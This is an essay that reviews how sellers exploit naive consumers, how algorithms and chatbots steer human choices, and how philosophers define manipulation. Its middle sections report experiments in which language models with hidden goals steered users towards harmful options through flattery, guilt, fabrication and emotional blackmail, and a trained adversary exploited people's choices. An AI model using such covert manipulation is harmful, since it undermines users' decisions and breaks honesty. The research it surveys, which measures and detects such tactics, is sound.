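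In *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control*, Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010) found that even a slight overestimate of one's own self-control can be expensive in credit markets. In a simplified version of their model, a borrower may repay $100 next month or $180 the month after. She thinks her β next month will be 0.6, so she expects the later payment to feel like $108 and plans to pay on time. Her β is really 0.5, so when the month comes the later payment feels like $90 and she puts it off. Even if she had guessed 0.51, the lender could have set the later payment at $198. She would have expected it to feel like $101 and planned to pay on time, but it would have felt like $99 and she would have delayed.

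Heidhues and Kőszegi assume that lenders compete, so they use revenue from late repayment to advertise cheaper terms. Those terms lead the borrower to think that credit is cheap, and she borrows too much. She then repays later, and on a more painful schedule, than she would have chosen in advance. Someone who underestimates her self-control comes to no harm in the model. Heidhues and Kőszegi see the same pattern in credit cards that charge no interest if the customer clears the balance within a month, but charge interest on every purchase if she leaves even a dollar unpaid. Hong Ru and Antoinette Schoar found that card companies send less educated Americans offers with lower introductory rates and higher late fees.

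Heidhues and Kőszegi propose banning large penalties for putting off small repayments, as United States rules on mortgages and credit cards partly did in 2008 and 2009. A borrower who can delay a little for a small charge will no longer badly mispredict what she will pay. Lending falls in their model, as opponents of such rules said it would, but this is a benefit because naive borrowers had been borrowing too much. They judge a borrower's welfare by what she wanted when she signed, but in their model borrowing too much also leaves her worse off by what she wants when the payments fall due. The case for the ban requires that borrowers not be too naive, since a very naive borrower will misjudge even a simple interest rate.

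### Whether competition protects buyers

Competition prevents some exploitation. In the lecture slides *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) describes a man who believes that eating an apple will save his life and would pay $10 million for one. His mistake costs him nothing, because shops sell apples to everyone at the same price. If he believes that only one farm's apples will save him, the farmer can charge him a fortune.

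Laibson also constructs a money pump, or Dutch book, for a naive person with a β of 0.5. The person has 3 units to consume today, 2 tomorrow and 1 the day after. He would like to divide what is left after today evenly between the other two days, and he wrongly believes that he will still want this tomorrow. A trader with no competitors offers him 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46, and he accepts. The next day, he wants to consume more immediately and less later, so he accepts a second trade that gives him 1.84 that day and 0.92 on the last. Each trade reduces his total consumption, and he ends up with less on every day than he had at the start.

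If traders compete, they have to offer fair prices. The man can then exchange his 2 and 1 for 1.5 and 1.5, change his mind and exchange them back, losing nothing. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) proved more generally that nobody in a competitive market makes a series of trades that leaves them with strictly less than they started with, whatever they believe about their future behaviour. The proof assumes that trading is free and that preferences are time-separable, which means roughly that how much someone enjoys consuming on one day does not depend on what they consume on another. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that trading costs make Dutch books plausible, but only for people who are wrong about their own future behaviour.

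Avoiding a Dutch book does not guarantee a good outcome. In another of Laibson's examples, a person starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for the three days. On each of the first two days, she trades later consumption at fair prices to have more at once, and she ends up with 3, 2 and 1. Her total is still 6, but judged by her preferences on each day, she would have been better off not trading. The outcome is the same whether she is naive or sophisticated.

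The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller argue in their 2015 book *Phishing for Phools* that competition causes exploitation. If people have a weakness that somebody can profit from, some firm will find it, and firms that hold back will lose business to those that exploit it. One of their examples is a bakery chain that puts its outlets where people passing through airports and shopping centres will smell its cinnamon rolls. Critics object that the book relies on stories and does not explain how to tell which markets will exploit people and which will protect them. Gabaix and Laibson attribute to Carl Shapiro an older argument that a firm can win customers by exposing its rivals' tricks and offering a better deal.

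Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example shows how Shapiro's argument can fail, and helps answer the critics' question. Laibson and Yariv's theorem applies where people can trade again at market prices whenever they change their minds. But a hotel guest who wants to make a telephone call has already checked in, and Heidhues and Kőszegi's borrower has already signed with a single lender. Firms competed for both customers before they committed. That competition lowered the advertised price but not the later charges, which the customers had left out of their comparison. Exploitation is therefore most likely where people choose a seller before they find out how they will behave.

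More sellers may not help buyers much. In a calculation in Laibson's slides, buyers misjudge the value of what they buy, and their errors follow a bell curve. Going from ten identical firms to a million then reduces the markup of price over cost by only about two-thirds.

### Errors that the seller did not cause

In the first gym example, the buyer knew the fee and what it covered. Her only mistake was about how often she would go, and she had already made it when she walked in. On the traditional definition, a gym that merely displays its prices has therefore not deceived her about her self-control, but it has used an error that it did not cause. Selling to a mistaken customer is not enough to count as using the error. In the apple example, a shop that charges the usual price gains no more from the man's mistake than from anyone else's purchase, while the farmer's price depends on the mistake.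 The gym is like the farmer because it collects 20 from a buyer who would have paid nothing had she known how she would behave.

Heidhues and Kőszegi's borrower is harder to classify because she has two false beliefs. She already believed that she would repay on time before she met the lender, but she came to believe that this loan would cost her $100 only when the lender showed her the contract. The lender knows that people like her will probably pay $180, and it designed the terms so that they would expect to pay $100. It has therefore intentionally caused a false belief without stating anything false.

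The lender included the late-payment option because it expected borrowers to misjudge whether they would use it. One can object that this isn't deception, because the lender supplied only true information and the borrower made the mistake herself. Otherwise, the objection goes, a bookseller would deceive every customer who buys a long novel and never finishes it. But the bookseller has no reason to want the book to go unread, and would sell it on the same terms to someone certain to finish it. The lender's intention therefore makes the charge of deception much stronger against it than against the bookseller or a gym with an ordinary price list.

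The seller's knowledge of the individual buyer also matters. A gym may know that most monthly members would save money with a pass, but not whether a particular member would, since one in five of those paying full price paid less than $10 per visit. Carson's wider definition of deception covers a seller who encourages a belief without thinking it true, such as a salesman who tells every customer that she will soon be coming three times a week. DellaVigna and Malmendier could not rule out this kind of sales pressure, so the average loss of $614 they report may include both members' own mistakes and mistakes that the staff encouraged.

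Sellers could often correct the error cheaply. When DellaVigna and Malmendier asked their 48 respondents to suppose they would go to the gym five times a month, 30 preferred the ten-visit pass to a monthly contract at $70. Making a price more prominent also helps, but only partly. Laibson describes an experiment with 76 iPod auctions, in which adding a dollar to the shipping charge raised the seller's revenue by $1.13 when the charge appeared at the checkout and by $0.66 when it appeared at the top of the page. Bidders who took full account of shipping would have bid a dollar less, leaving revenue unchanged. Even if a gym printed its average attendance on the form, a buyer could believe the figure and still expect to be an exception.

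## Algorithms that learn how to steer a person's choices

The gyms and lenders in the last section profited from weaknesses that economists can name and explain. A computer program can find weaknesses that nobody has named, if it gets feedback on how people respond. A simple example is automated A/B testing, which keeps whichever version of a web page sells most. More capable programs can also adapt to each person, using each choice that person makes to decide what to show next.

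### Training a program against a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such a program, which they call an adversary, and tested it on volunteers. They first recorded how people behaved in an ordinary version of a task, then trained a neural network to predict each person's next action. The network keeps a running summary of what the person has done and won so far, and uses it to compute a probability for each possible action. Training reduces the total of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the action the person actually took. A probability of 90% for that action adds about 0.1 to the total, while 10% adds about 2.3, so training penalizes confident mistakes most.

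Next, they trained the adversary against this network, which stood in for a person. The adversary controlled what the simulated person would see or win, and it scored whenever the simulated person did what the researchers wanted. Through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, it learned to favour moves that raised its total score over the task, even if they gained nothing immediately. Training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than volunteers could have supplied.

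Finally, they ran the trained adversary on new people. In two of the three tasks, the network followed each person's real actions and passed a running summary of them to the adversary, which used it to choose its next move.

Neither program contained a theory of human psychology, and the networks were small. Dezfouli and colleagues needed no more than ten units to model people in any of the tasks. They also tested the method on artificial players that learned by a standard formula. The adversary had no access to the formula, but it got these players to choose the target option 73% of the time. People's choices are less regular than those of the artificial players, but networks can capture some of the variation that basic learning models miss. *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* showed this with networks fitted to the choices of 862 people.

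### Choice, self-restraint and trust

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right. A smiley face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant they had won nothing. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay, but it had to place exactly 25 wins on each square over the whole task. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target, even though neither was better overall. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time. Equal numbers of wins would suggest a figure of 50%, but that baseline was not measured in a control group.

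Simulated games show how the adversary did this. It first placed several wins in a row on the target, then used up the other square's wins when the player was unlikely to choose it. Once a player had settled on the target, occasional wins were enough to keep them there. When some players tried the other square, won nothing and went straight back to the target, the adversary put a win on the other square just as they left it.

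Every face that people saw was accurate. Some people may have come to believe that the target option gave rewards more often, which was false over the whole task, but the experiment recorded their choices and not their beliefs.

False beliefs are a less likely explanation in the second task, which tested self-restraint, because people knew exactly what they were supposed to do. They had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare shape appeared in 10% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it had no access to people's responses. It exploited lapses in restraint by putting more of the rare shapes near the end, when people made more mistakes, but still spread them out, since a cluster would have made people more careful. The 139 people who faced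 it made an average of 11.7 errors, a small increase over the 9.5 made when the order was random.

The third task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units, each worth a cent, and could send some of them to a trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever the person sent. The adversary played the trustee and could return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. This version repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee who repaid at random.

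The same method can serve very different goals. Another version, tested on 155 people, was designed to equalize the two players' total earnings. If someone sent 10 units, for example, it would return about a third of the 30 it received, leaving each player with 20. The earnings gap was smaller than with either the random or the profit-seeking trustee.

The adversary learned to exploit a specific kind of player. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested the version trained on people against the formula-driven players, those players chose the target option only 55% of the time. Simulated people chose it 58% of the time against the version trained on the formula-driven players. Such an adversary needs data on people like those it will steer, and its predictions may fail in situations the data did not cover. In these experiments, the adversary also had unusual power because it controlled every win,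 shape or repayment. Few businesses control so much of what a customer experiences, though an app that decides when to give out rewards comes closer than a shop does.

*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) offers a geometric explanation of this kind of steering in choice and self-restraint tasks. It uses networks with only four units, small enough to chart how a person's preference moves after each kind of event. A fixed point is a preference that stays the same if the event keeps happening. In the choice task, the fixed point for going unrewarded moved from −0.24 to 1.11 in log-odds, or from a 44% to a 75% chance of choosing a given option. George and colleagues conclude that the adversary reshapes the whole pattern of a person's preferences instead of influencing one choice at a time.

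They also found that 36% of people resisted, and that these people had started out nearly indifferent. To detect covert steering, they propose fitting such a network to each user's activity records and looking for fixed points outside the normal range. But a shifted fixed point need not mean that someone has begun to learn differently. Dezfouli and colleagues froze the network that simulated people, so the simulated people could not change how they learned, yet they still chose the target 76% of the time. Real people may also have been learning in their usual way, but from an unusual series of rewards.

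### Conversations with a hidden goal

A chatbot controls much less of a person's situation, but it can choose its words. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to discuss hypothetical decisions with one of three AI assistants. The decisions were either financial, such as what to buy, or emotional, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, which people rated before and after the conversation. One assistant tried to help the user. Another had hidden instructions to steer the user towards a harmful option, and the third had such instructions plus a set of established psychological tactics. The table shows how often people switched.

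| Assistant | Financial: to a harmful option | Financial: to the best option | Emotional: to a harmful option | Emotional: to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal, but the gap between the two assistants is large in both sets of figures. Adding the tactics barely changed how often people switched to a harmful option.

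Most people rated the manipulative assistants as helpful. Sabour and colleagues did not ask whether the assistant had an ulterior motive, but some people said unprompted that they suspected one. In the financial conversations, 13% did so with the hidden-goal assistant and 29% with the one that also had tactics. In the emotional conversations, the figures were 8% and 10%. Others may have been suspicious without mentioning it.

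Few of the tactics involved inventing facts. The third assistant fabricated information in 3.9% of its replies about money and 1.9% of those about emotional problems, while it appealed to pleasant feelings in 30% and 46%, respectively. The fabrication figures probably understate how much it misled people, because one kind of harmful financial option was a nonexistent product, and just recommending it could create a false belief.

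### Tactics used and choices changed

A model that uses more manipulative tactics does not necessarily change more minds, so Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured the use of tactics separately from their effect on people. The researchers, who worked at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. Two groups talked to the model, which had a hidden goal. Its instructions were to use specific manipulative tactics with one group and not to deceive or invent misinformation with the other. A control group read cards that favoured one side.

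Participants rated their views on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. They could then act on those views, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. The petitions, charities and products were fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards.

Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model told to use them, and in 8.8% of replies from the model not told to. The two models still changed people's views and actions on policy to a similar extent, and both changed them more than the cards did.

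Results on the other topics were mixed. In finance, telling the model to manipulate people made them more likely to strengthen a view they already held, but no more likely to reverse their view or invest their bonus. In health, the model told to manipulate reversed more people's views than the cards or the model without those instructions did. The model without those instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening existing views. The cards were unusually effective on this topic, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

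People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are correlations, so they may partly reflect how the model responded to people. For example, a model might appeal to guilt when someone is already resisting.

Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of changed views and actions "persuasive efficacy", because a conversation can also change minds by giving good reasons. Good reasons are less likely to explain Sabour and colleagues' results, since they designed the promoted options to be harmful. Neither experiment included a model that openly stated its goal, so neither shows how much of the effect depended on hiding that goal.

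Other researchers avoid testing on people by simulating the user. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models in 1,000 scenarios, including consumer advice and emotional support. Each conversation lasted four turns, with another language model playing the user. A judge model then read the assistant's replies and written reasoning and scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation tactics. Four models averaged more than 30 points out of a possible 150: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite comparable general abilities, which suggests that a more capable model is not necessarily more manipulative.

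The models never flatly denied facts in the 13,000 conversations. Flattering feedback was among their most common tactics, while fabrication and false claims of authority were rare but were associated with steep falls in the simulated user's resistance. Across 65 averages, one for each model in each type of scenario, the correlation between the total tactics score and resistance was −0.89. This relationship is much more consistent than the one Akbulut and colleagues found with real people, probably in part because the user was simulated. They also found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated users than in those with people. *CogManip* is therefore better evidence about what models write than about what people would do.

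When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to pursue a particular outcome, such as keeping the user talking, it used more emotional blackmail and encouraged more dependence. Telling it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy reduced both. Neither instruction made much difference to how well users resisted GPT-5.4.

### Whether a program can manipulate

Many definitions of manipulation require intent, and it is disputed whether a program can have it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four features that such definitions draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

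A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by diagramming causes and effects. It exists if a path leads from the system's actions through the user's state of mind to the reward. A recommender rewarded for viewing time has such a path, because it could increase viewing time by changing what users want to watch. The incentive alone is not enough for manipulation, though, because the system may never learn to act on it.

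Carroll and colleagues define a system as having intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective, which does not require consciousness. One proposed test is whether the system would have learned to behave differently if its actions had had different effects. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary seems to pass, since it learned one strategy against people and another against formula-driven players. Such tests are harder to apply to a language model, because its objectives and its model of the world cannot be inspected.

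Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to influence them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, though others disagree. Asking users whether they noticed the influence is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes.

Harm means leaving someone worse off than they would otherwise have been, so identifying it depends on what would otherwise have happened. A news recommender changes its readers' beliefs, but so would a rival recommender or a newspaper. Comparing readers with how they were before they used the recommender would count learning as harm. Any other comparison involves a judgment about which changes are good.

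Carroll and colleagues see problems with both requiring intent in a definition of manipulation and leaving it out. Nobody can yet measure intent reliably. But without an intent requirement, a system that does something harmful and covert once, while trying out random actions, counts as a manipulator even if it never does so again.

Philosophers have suggested several ways around this. One is to say that software is manipulative only in a looser sense, and to look for intentions in the people behind it. This works for a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write messages from a supposed relative in trouble. It works less well for a shop owner who turns on automated A/B testing and never looks at the winning design, which happens to hide the cancel button. She did not mean to trick anyone. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) argues that she may still be acting manipulatively,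 because she wanted a design that worked and did not care how. On Klenk's account, influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and the method was not chosen in order to show people reasons.

If "aim" means function, Klenk's account also does not require anyone to intend manipulation. The function of a button suggesting the next video may be to keep people watching, whatever its designers intended. If showing users reasons is not part of that function, the button is manipulative. Klenk acknowledges that all generative AI might then count as manipulative, which would make the label useless for telling acceptable systems from unacceptable ones.

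Google DeepMind researchers have also proposed a definition that does not mention intent. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) calls an AI's output manipulative if it is likely to change or reinforce what users believe, prefer or do; works by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or by misrepresenting information; and is likely to undermine the quality or independence of users' decisions. Akbulut and colleagues built their evaluation on this work, and the evaluation supplied results for Gemini 3's published safety documentation. They describe manipulation as "deliberately" getting round a person's capacity to reason, but they measured it by counting tactics in the text. Both papers treat deception as a special case of manipulation.

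The European Commission's proposed ban on manipulative AI, as El-Sayed and colleagues quote it from 2023, covered techniques with either "the objective" or "the effect" of distorting people's behaviour. A company could not escape the ban just by showing that it hadn't intended the distortion. The ban applied only to techniques that caused significant harm or were likely to, so a system could meet DeepMind's definition and still be legal.

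A weakness of counting tactics is that the same words can serve different purposes. Klenk's example is "you promised to give it to me!", which could be part of a guilt trip or a fair reminder. He suggests comparing a system's output with what it would have produced if its goal had been to show the person relevant reasons. This comparison is hard to make for a chatbot but easy for Dezfouli and colleagues' choice task, because a program with that goal would have let people see that the two squares gave rewards equally often.

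## What makes an influence manipulative, and whether it must be hidden

Klenk's definition is one of several that classify even everyday behaviour differently, as three cases show. A surgeon who wants a patient to have an operation tells him that 90% of patients survive it, knowing that he would be more likely to refuse if she said that 10% die. A mother who dislikes a minor decision of her daughter's asks how her daughter can do this to her after all the hardship of raising her. A man in a bad mood is asked whether a street leads to the market. He knows, but says he has no idea because he wants to avoid a conversation. The last two cases come from Cohen's *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (2023). The table applies the main accounts to all three.

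| What makes an influence manipulative | The surgeon's wording | The mother's guilt trip | The man's lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| It bypasses reason | Yes, if the patient does not notice its effect | No | No |
| It tricks the target into a faulty state of mind | Yes, if the surgeon thinks it distorts his judgement | Yes, if the mother thinks the guilt is undeserved | Yes |
| It applies pressure short of coercion | No | Yes | No |
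| It deceives or plays on a weakness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It works by leading the target into a mistake | Yes, if it misleads him | Yes, if the daughter gives in against her own judgement | Yes |
| The influencer does not care whether it shows the target reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is enough like the clearest cases | Yes | Yes | No |
| It is hidden | Yes | No | Yes |

The surgeon might object that she had to describe the odds somehow, and that either wording would have pushed the patient one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her to a man on an underground train so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into one another. He deliberately knocks a rival for a job out of the door as it closes, so that the rival will be late for the interview. He could not have avoided bumping into people, but that does not excuse knocking his rival off the train on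 purpose.

### Bypassing reason

Many writers hold that manipulation bypasses a person's capacity to reason. Taken literally, this describes the popular idea of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes people buy a drink without any thought. Everyday influence seldom works that way. The daughter thinks about what her mother said, and the person looking for the market reasons soundly from a false answer, so on a literal reading neither the mother nor the man manipulates anyone.

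A looser reading covers every influence that does not work by giving reasons, which is too broad. It would include wearing cologne on a date and graphic smoking warnings that contain no new information for smokers, and few people would call either manipulation.

A common compromise is that manipulation either bypasses the target's reason or subverts it by making the target reason badly. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, uses an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin to show that a manipulator can also exploit good reasoning. James will inherit money if his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes in God and is convinced that he would have no reason to live if God did not exist. Hoping that Jacques will kill himself, James gives him the best arguments against God's existence. Jacques reflects on them, accepts them and kills himself. James did not impair Jacques's reasoning but relied on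 it to get the inheritance.

Gorin concludes that manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track the target's reasons. This includes giving someone good reasons while acting from an unrelated motive. Cohen objects that ulterior motives matter in some conversations and not in others. Suppose Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He truthfully tells her she would make useful contacts there, while hoping she will bring a friend he likes. Cohen thinks this isn't manipulation, but that it would be if David sought Dina out to tell her the same thing, knowing she was attracted to him. Gorin's definition doesn't mention who started the conversation, so anyone applying it already needs some sense of what manipulation is.

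### Trickery

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) considered cases that seem to have little in common, including a swindler's lie, an advertisement linking a car with youth, and a friend who sulks until he gets his way. He proposed that each is an attempt to lead someone astray. He compared beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the facts and draw attention to what matters. Manipulating someone means trying to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting.

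Deception is then the kind of manipulation that works on beliefs, but a manipulator can also lead someone astray with the truth. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jack reminds Jill that her employer may soon lay people off, because she gives in more easily when she is anxious. The lay-offs are a real possibility, and she may be right to worry about them, but they have no bearing on whose family to visit.

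The ideals that count are the influencer's own. Noggle chose this standard because reasonable people disagree about which emotions fit a situation, and because it makes manipulation parallel to lying, which depends on whether the speaker believes the statement. By this standard, the surgeon does not manipulate her patient if she believes that his fear is excessive and that gentler wording will correct it, because she is trying to improve his judgement. The mother likewise does not manipulate her daughter if she sincerely believes that the guilt is deserved.

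Noggle's account makes the charge of manipulation too easy to escape. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, imagines a man named Egon who believes that the ideal state for other people is whatever best serves Egon. He deceives them and plays on their feelings, but he never tries to move them away from what he considers their ideal state, so on Noggle's account he can never manipulate anyone. Some philosophers prefer an objective standard, which would count Egon as a manipulator, but they must then say which emotions really are appropriate.

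Anne Barnhill (2014) keeps the idea of falling short of ideals and adds that manipulation makes the target fall short in ways that are typically or probably not in their interest. On her account, a surgeon who uses careful wording to get a patient to accept an operation he needs may not be manipulating him. But the long debate about nudges suggests that many people think it is possible to manipulate someone for their own good.

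### Pressure and weakness

Some familiar tactics do not look like trickery. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes a terrible cook who tells his wife he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat his food. She can give in without believing anything false or feeling anything inappropriate.

Such cases suggest that manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King in which a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that he needs it and could refuse, but he finds refusing awkward. Most writers who defend this view claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation. The view would fail as a complete account because it leaves out the surgeon's wording and every kind of deception.

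The amount of pressure does not separate manipulation from coercion either. In Cohen's example, a gang member threatens to beat a man up unless he hands over his shoes, and a rich man who enjoys toying with people offers the same man a million dollars for the shoes. The threat is coercion, but Cohen regards the offer as manipulation, even though the man may find it much harder to resist.

In 1978, Joel Rudinow combined trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's behaviour through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Pressure counts as manipulation only when the influencer aims it at a weakness that he expects will make the target unable to resist. This definition fits all three test cases, since the man at the street corner deceives and the other two play on weaknesses. But it does not explain why deception and playing on a weakness belong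 in the same category.

Rudinow's definition may also exclude some cases of manipulation. Cohen describes a beggar who follows a family until they go into an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money. The father often gives to charity, his hand is already in his pocket, and he wants to set an example for his children, who are watching, so he gives. Cohen uses the case against Noggle, because the father acts on his own values and nothing is wrong with his state of mind. It may also be a problem for Rudinow, because the beggar tells no lies and generosity is hardly a weakness, though embarrassment in front of one's children might be.

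### Manipulation as causing mistakes

In his 2025 book on manipulation, Noggle explains both trickery and pressure with what he calls the Mistake Account, on which manipulation is influence that works by causing a mistake. Trickery leads the target into a faulty state of mind, while pressure leads her into akrasia, or weakness of will, in which she acts against her own judgement of what is best. The daughter, for example, may see that she owes her mother nothing in this matter and decide to keep to her plan, but then give in to escape the unpleasantness. Deception is still a special case of manipulation on this account, because a false belief is a faulty state of mind.

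Cohen replies that people can give in to manipulation and be right to do so. In an example he takes from Barnhill, two parents are discussing whether to go camping. The one who wants to go asks the children who would like to, and they cheer. The other parent correctly judges that it is now better to go than to disappoint them. This looks like manipulation by pressure, but neither parent has made a mistake.

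One possible answer is that the first parent changed the situation and not the other's mind. In 1996 Noggle set such cases aside, comparing them to herding cattle and manipulation proper to riding a horse. Cohen thinks this distinction is hard to maintain now that so much of the debate is about nudges, which work by changing people's surroundings. Noggle has since counted some nudges as manipulative. He argues that customers who choose a salad because a cafeteria put it at eye level are responding to something that should not matter. Cohen answers that taking the first decent dish is sensible on a short lunch break, just as it was sensible for Simon's house seller to take the first good offer.

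The dispute continues. In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced an exchange between Noggle and Cohen for September 2026, with comments from four other authors in March 2027.

### Carelessness about reasons

On Klenk's account, whether an influence is manipulative depends only on how the influencer chose the method, so there is no need to find a mistake. A persuader, unlike a manipulator, would change methods if hers did not help the target see his reasons. Klenk compares manipulation with bullshit as Harry Frankfurt describes it, where the speaker does not care whether what he says is true.

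One advantage of the account is that it covers people who manipulate with good arguments. Klenk describes a politician who does not care about the environment but finds that voters do, gives them sound reasons for protecting it and wins office. The voters' beliefs are reasonable, so it is hard to say that she tricked them into a faulty state of mind. The account still counts her as manipulative, since she used reasons only because they worked.

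Nearly all deception is manipulation on this account, since people rarely lie in order to show someone their reasons. Much of ordinary family life may be manipulation too. Klenk accepts that lovers and parents of young children often manipulate, and treats whether they do anything wrong as a separate question.

A harder case for Klenk is someone who does care about the target's reasons. Cohen imagines Michael, who advises Rachel to take a master's degree because it would be best for her. Michael plans to take one himself, but Rachel has a compulsive need to do the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his enthusiasm and gives his advice in a flat voice. Cohen thinks Michael manipulates her. Yet Michael chose the flat voice to help her respond to the reasons he was giving, which is what Klenk asks of a persuader. Klenk could reply that Michael only removed an obstacle to persuasion, and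 Cohen's verdict is not obviously right.

### Doing without a definition

Cohen concludes from the counterexamples that no set of conditions will pick out every case of manipulation and nothing else. In his view, people recognise manipulation by how closely it resembles clear cases, which are connected by the metaphor of operating a person like a machine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, features that make the metaphor more fitting include getting into the target's head, exploiting psychological vulnerabilities, concealing what one is doing, and acting in ways that people would not expect in the situation. None of these is essential, and manipulation shades into other kinds of influence.

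The man who lies about the market deceives the passer-by because that is the quickest way to get rid of her. He needs no insight into her mind and has no plan that involves her. Cohen therefore denies that he manipulates her, although Noggle would have to say that he does. For Cohen, deception and manipulation overlap, but each can occur without the other.

A single counterexample cannot refute a theory that has no strict conditions, but the theory also gives little help when people disagree. If Cohen thinks that Michael manipulates Rachel and Klenk does not, counting features is unlikely to settle the matter. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, worry more generally that when philosophers test definitions against imagined cases, they rely on intuitions that may be peculiar to educated people in rich Western countries. They also point out that if manipulative acts have no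 essential feature in common, the same moral reason cannot count against all of them.

Cohen also applies the word "manipulation" very widely. He includes harmless efforts to calm someone's insecurities or smooth over an awkward moment, and concludes that manipulation is not typically bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who call an influence manipulative usually mean to criticise it.

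Barnhill has suggested that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying which feature of an influence people object to. People often object to secrecy, and some philosophers define manipulation simply as hidden influence.

### The case for hidden influence

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) argue that manipulation is at its core hidden influence, meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. In a related paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they describe online manipulators as covertly exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions.

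The account fits manipulation through cognitive biases well. The surgeon's patient hears every word she says but does not notice that her wording is influencing him. The account also explains simply why manipulation threatens people's control over their own choices, since people cannot examine an influence they do not know about.

It is less clear how well hidden the influence has to be. The pre-ticked donation box was printed on the form, so donors could have noticed it by reading carefully, but many people overlook such boxes. Whether donors could "easily" have noticed it depends on how much attention it is fair to expect from someone filling in a form.

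Hidden influence need not be deceptive. Cohen gives the example of someone who wants to jump the queue for a photocopier. People are more likely to let someone in if they are given a reason, and research has found that "because I have to make some copies" works as well as a real one. The statement is true and tells the other person nothing new. Someone who steps aside probably doesn't realise that an empty reason made the difference, but they need not have formed a false belief.

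The mother's guilt trip is a more serious difficulty, because her daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing and gives in anyway. Nagging and peer pressure are often just as open. Werner notes that Susser and colleagues treat open influence as either coercion or persuasion, even if it uses bad reasons. The guilt trip doesn't fit either label well, because the mother makes no threat that leaves her daughter without an acceptable alternative, and the daughter does not accept that a hard upbringing is a reason to change her plans.

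### Whether all manipulation conceals its aim

A manipulator can use an open method while hiding her aim. In *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, Bělohrad (2019) argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. As Cohen reconstructs the argument, no manipulator is transparent about what she really intends, and this deceives the target by giving him a false belief about her state of mind. If an influence is completely open and the target still cannot resist it, Bělohrad classifies it as coercion.

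Cohen rejects the claim that manipulators always hide their intentions. Besides the guilt trip, he describes Delilah, who puts on a seductive robe whenever she wants Samson to tell her something he would rather keep private. Samson knows what she is doing, and it usually works.

Bělohrad accepts that victims sometimes see through a manipulator. His test is whether the manipulator could be completely explicit about her intentions and still succeed. Cohen sees no reason to adopt this test. A mother can make her daughter feel guilty by behaving as though she were hurt, even if the daughter understands what her mother is doing. If the mother merely announced that she could behave this way, she would not be doing what produces the guilt.

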